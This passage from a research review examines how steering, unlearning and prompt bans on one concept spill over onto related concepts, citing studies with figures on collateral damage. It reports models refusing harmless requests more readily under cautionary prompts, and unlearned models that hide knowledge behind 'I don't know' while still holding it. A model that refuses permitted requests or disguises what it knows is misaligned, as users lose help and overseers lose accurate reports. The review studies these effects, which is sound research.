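The damage shrinks quickly as concepts become less similar. If an activation points along u with a score of 1, projecting out v reduces that score to 1 − (u · v)². The remaining score is about 0.08 when the cosine between u and v is 0.96, and 0.75 when the cosine is 0.5.

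A more careful edit can do little to protect very close neighbours. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a method for rotating an activation by a chosen amount with as little disruption as possible, while keeping its length fixed. In the example, h has length √5, and any vector of that length with no goblin component has a gremlin score of at most 0.28 × √5, or about 0.63, compared with 2.2 before the edit.

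The formula is exact, but it describes scores at one layer, and later layers can rebuild or weaken a concept. It also predicts serious damage only if related concepts have similar directions. Goblins and gremlins probably do, since texts about them have much in common, but the cosine between their directions could be far below 0.96. A ban in a prompt doesn't subtract a fixed direction, so the formula applies to it only if the ban acts like a projection.

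### Side effects of steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how well the similarity between two behaviours' directions predicts side effects. They steered three open models along directions for behaviours such as thoroughness, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, so it typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20–0.25 points, while steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

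The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. In 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap at the edited layer can't produce opposite signs, because adding an amount α of v changes the score along u by α(u · v), and adding the same amount of u changes the score along v equally. Later layers must therefore be responsible for much of the effect.

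These behaviours are mostly ways of answering rather than subjects like goblins. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects, and side effects among creatures might match the geometry better. The results also exclude the worst damage to fluency, because Ong and colleagues used only strengths at which the text didn't break down.

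Steering can have beneficial side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 results on measures that the steering wasn't meant to affect, using three models and five steering methods. Of these results, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 didn't change. The harmful changes were larger and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes.

### How far unlearning spreads

For unlearning, researchers have measured how the damage changes with distance from the target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, started from 584 topics behind the WMDP biology questions and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote about 353,000 multiple-choice questions on those articles. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other influenza viruses, articles around 50th to 100th place include rhinovirus, and those beyond 500th place are essentially unrelated.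 The ripple effect at distance x is

R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after), over topics at distance x

All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B caused the largest accuracy losses near the target topic, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. Accuracy recovered smoothly with one method, which trains the model to imitate a model ignorant of the topic. Gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance.

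This fits the geometric argument but doesn't test it, because the distances between Wikipedia articles came from a separate text-embedding model. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that gradient-based methods may suppress two subjects together just because the two often co-occur in the training data.

Unlearning lowered performance on the exact WMDP questions much more than on questions about the closest neighbouring concepts. Performance fell less even on differently worded questions about the same topic. The researchers conclude that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings more than the concepts behind them. This fits the earlier evidence that rewording a question can recover "forgotten" answers.

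However, the size of this gap may depend partly on the questions. The correct answer was B or C in 82% of the generated questions, and a model that always chose C would score 44%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance doesn't matter because the model answers the same questions before and after unlearning. Their argument holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter the model favours when it doesn't know the answer.

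### What standard benchmarks miss

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, asked for written answers instead of letters. They took keywords from the texts a model was supposed to forget and wrote harmless questions around them. If a text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, for example, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning an incomplete answer or gibberish:

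| Unlearning method | Neighbouring questions, average score | Answers scoring 1 afterwards | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with a retain set | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |

None of the original models' answers scored 1. A developer who checked only MMLU would have noticed almost no change. Part of the difference may come from MMLU's multiple-choice format, since a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph. But the RMU model's score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers on general subjects, fell only from 7.26 to 6.96, so its problems were concentrated near the forgotten material.

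The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 98.7%, for irrelevant or nonsensical answers, but a search procedure selected those prompts because the RMU model failed on them. The figure therefore shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The neighbouring questions give a better estimate of that because Ko and colleagues wrote them without looking at the unlearned models' answers.

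Fine-tuning one unlearned model on the harmless questions it had failed raised its average score on the neighbouring questions from 3.5 to above 7. But it also raised the rate of harmful answers on the material it had been trained to forget, from zero to 10% with one training method and 90% with another. In this model, at least, unlearning hadn't cleanly separated the harmful material from harmless questions that used the same words.

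These results seem to conflict with *RippleBench*, where performance fell much less on close neighbours than on the target. This may be because Ko and colleagues' questions reused words from the forgotten texts, so they would trigger any method that responds mainly to wording. Neither study measured activations, so we can't tell whether the model's representations of neighbouring concepts weakened. A model that produces gibberish is doing more than politely avoiding a topic, but it could still have the knowledge and be unable to express it. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also process images.

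### Prompting, steering and unlearning on the same test

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compared all three approaches by trying to make Llama 3 8B forget famous people. A model that has forgotten Stephen King shouldn't know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The prompt told the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, and the last column divides the fall in the neighbours' score by the fall in the target's:

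| Method | Facts about the target | Neighbouring facts | Neighbour points lost per target point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | – |
| Prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 0.52 |
| Steering | 34.8 | 42.6 | 1.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 0.34 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 33.1 | 67.4 | 0.50 |

The prompt suppressed the target most, but it also lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts by over a third. Steering lowered the score on neighbouring facts more than the score on the target. The ratios are only a rough guide, because Jin and colleagues didn't adjust the methods to suppress the target equally, and the last few points of suppression may harm neighbouring facts the most.

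General benchmarks again missed most of the damage. MMLU accuracy stayed within about two points of the original 65.7% for every method in the table. Steering lowered the general trivia score from 53.5 to 17.9 but barely changed the fluency score, which went from 705.8 to 703.7. The fluency score is based on the variety of short word sequences, so it detects repetition but not fluent mistakes.

Training the model to answer "I don't know" can make avoidance look like forgetting. On neighbouring facts, the model's score for answering questions fell from 85.3 to 45.6, but its score for filling in blanks fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model apparently retained much of the knowledge but had learned not to give it in answers to questions.

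The prompted model still had its knowledge of the neighbours, so its lower scores on them could come from avoidance or from weaker activity while the prompt was present. They could also reflect a reasonable reading of the instruction, since someone who had never heard of King might well know less about films of his books. The effect also varied by model. With Phi-3 Mini, the prompt lowered the target's score from 51.8 to 36.0 but the neighbours' only from 58.3 to 54.0.

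### Does a prompt make the model more careful or just more cautious?

A model that avoids gnomes under a ban on goblins may have misjudged what the ban covers, or it may have become more reluctant to mention any creature. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities for refusals. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones it refuses, then

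d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

Average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. With d′ fixed at 2.4, the drop in c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also made the models refuse more readily without reliably improving d′.

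These were general safety instructions, so they don't show that a ban on one concept spreads to its neighbours. Three of the models answered no more than 30 requests each. But the same method would work for concepts. An experimenter could ban goblins, treat answers about gnomes as the safe cases, and check whether a clearer ban helps the model distinguish goblins from gnomes or just makes it avoid gnomes too.

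Some evidence suggests that avoidance extends to inputs with similar internal representations, although it comes from safety training rather than from instructions to avoid a concept. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models learn to treat harmless parts of harmful training requests as triggers for refusal. Models were more likely to refuse harmless queries whose activations were closer to these triggers, and rewording the queries to be less similar reduced the refusals.

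A ban can also push an answer towards neighbouring concepts. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, answers given under a ban leaned slightly towards the banned concept, but it is unclear whether the ban caused this. The clearest case of substitution is in *Forbidden Facts*, where banning "Football" suppressed close neighbours such as "Futbol" but promoted the more distant "Tennis".

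### Do stereotypes move elsewhere?

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, argue that safety training moves stereotypes instead of removing them. In their example, a model refuses to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar, members of a high and a low caste, to lead a temple committee. Yet it chooses "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about someone "pure and sacred". They tested seven models on tasks ranging from open choices between groups to indirect tests such as filling in blanks, and calculated

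stereotype score = stereotypical choices / prompts answered

GPT-5.4-mini stereotyped more in explicit decisions than in sentence completion, scoring 1.00 and 0.57. This is the largest gap cited in the abstract, 0.43, but it contradicts the abstract's claim that models resist stereotypes in explicit tests and reproduce them in implicit ones. The model refused 22.9% of the explicit prompts and 1.6% of the implicit ones. Even if those refusals are counted as unstereotyped, it chose the stereotype in about 77% of the explicit cases and 56% of the implicit ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the claim better, scoring only 0.16 on one explicit task.

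A more convincing result is that the models refused negative stereotypes more often than positive ones. On average, they refused 8.7% of the caste prompts that paired a group with a negative description, but only 1.0% of those that paired one with a positive description. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Training may therefore have been more effective at stopping the models from pairing "Chamar" with "polluted" than "Brahmin" with "pure", although both pairings express the same hierarchy.

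That result shows that an association remained, but it doesn't show that the association changed. To show that suppressing the insult strengthened the compliment, Kumar and colleagues would need to compare the same models before and after safety training. Sun and colleagues made that comparison for race and found more implicit bias after training. Neither study used a prompt telling the model to avoid a concept.

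### Measuring a neighbour under a ban

No published experiment seems to measure how banning a concept in a prompt changes the activations for related concepts. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) comes close by studying how safety prompts affect the representations of harmful queries and similar harmless ones. But its prompts don't ban a particular concept, and its paired queries share a verb more than a subject. In one pair, the harmful query is about how to capture a person, and the harmless one is about how to capture precious moments with a camera.

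A suitable experiment could reuse the copying task, with a sentence about a gremlin and four prompts: a ban on goblins, a passing mention of goblins, a ban on violins, and no mention of any of them. Researchers would measure the gremlin score only at the copied words and divide the gremlin direction into two parts:

u = (u · v) v + u_only

The first part lies along the goblin direction v, and u_only is the part that gremlins don't share with goblins. If the ban lowered the score only along v, gremlins would lose only what they share with goblins, as they would if v were projected out. If it also lowered the score along u_only, the ban would have suppressed the gremlin concept itself. Repeating the test with trolls, caves and violins would show how the effect changes as concepts become less related to goblins.

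The same models should then write stories freely under the four prompts. Fewer gremlins under the goblin ban than under the other prompts would indicate avoidance, and more would indicate that the model was substituting gremlins for goblins. If gremlins became rarer and activity along u_only had also fallen, the researchers could restore that activity while leaving the ban in place. If gremlins then returned to the stories, the weaker representation was causing the avoidance. If the activity had not fallen, the model was avoiding gremlins while still representing them at full strength.
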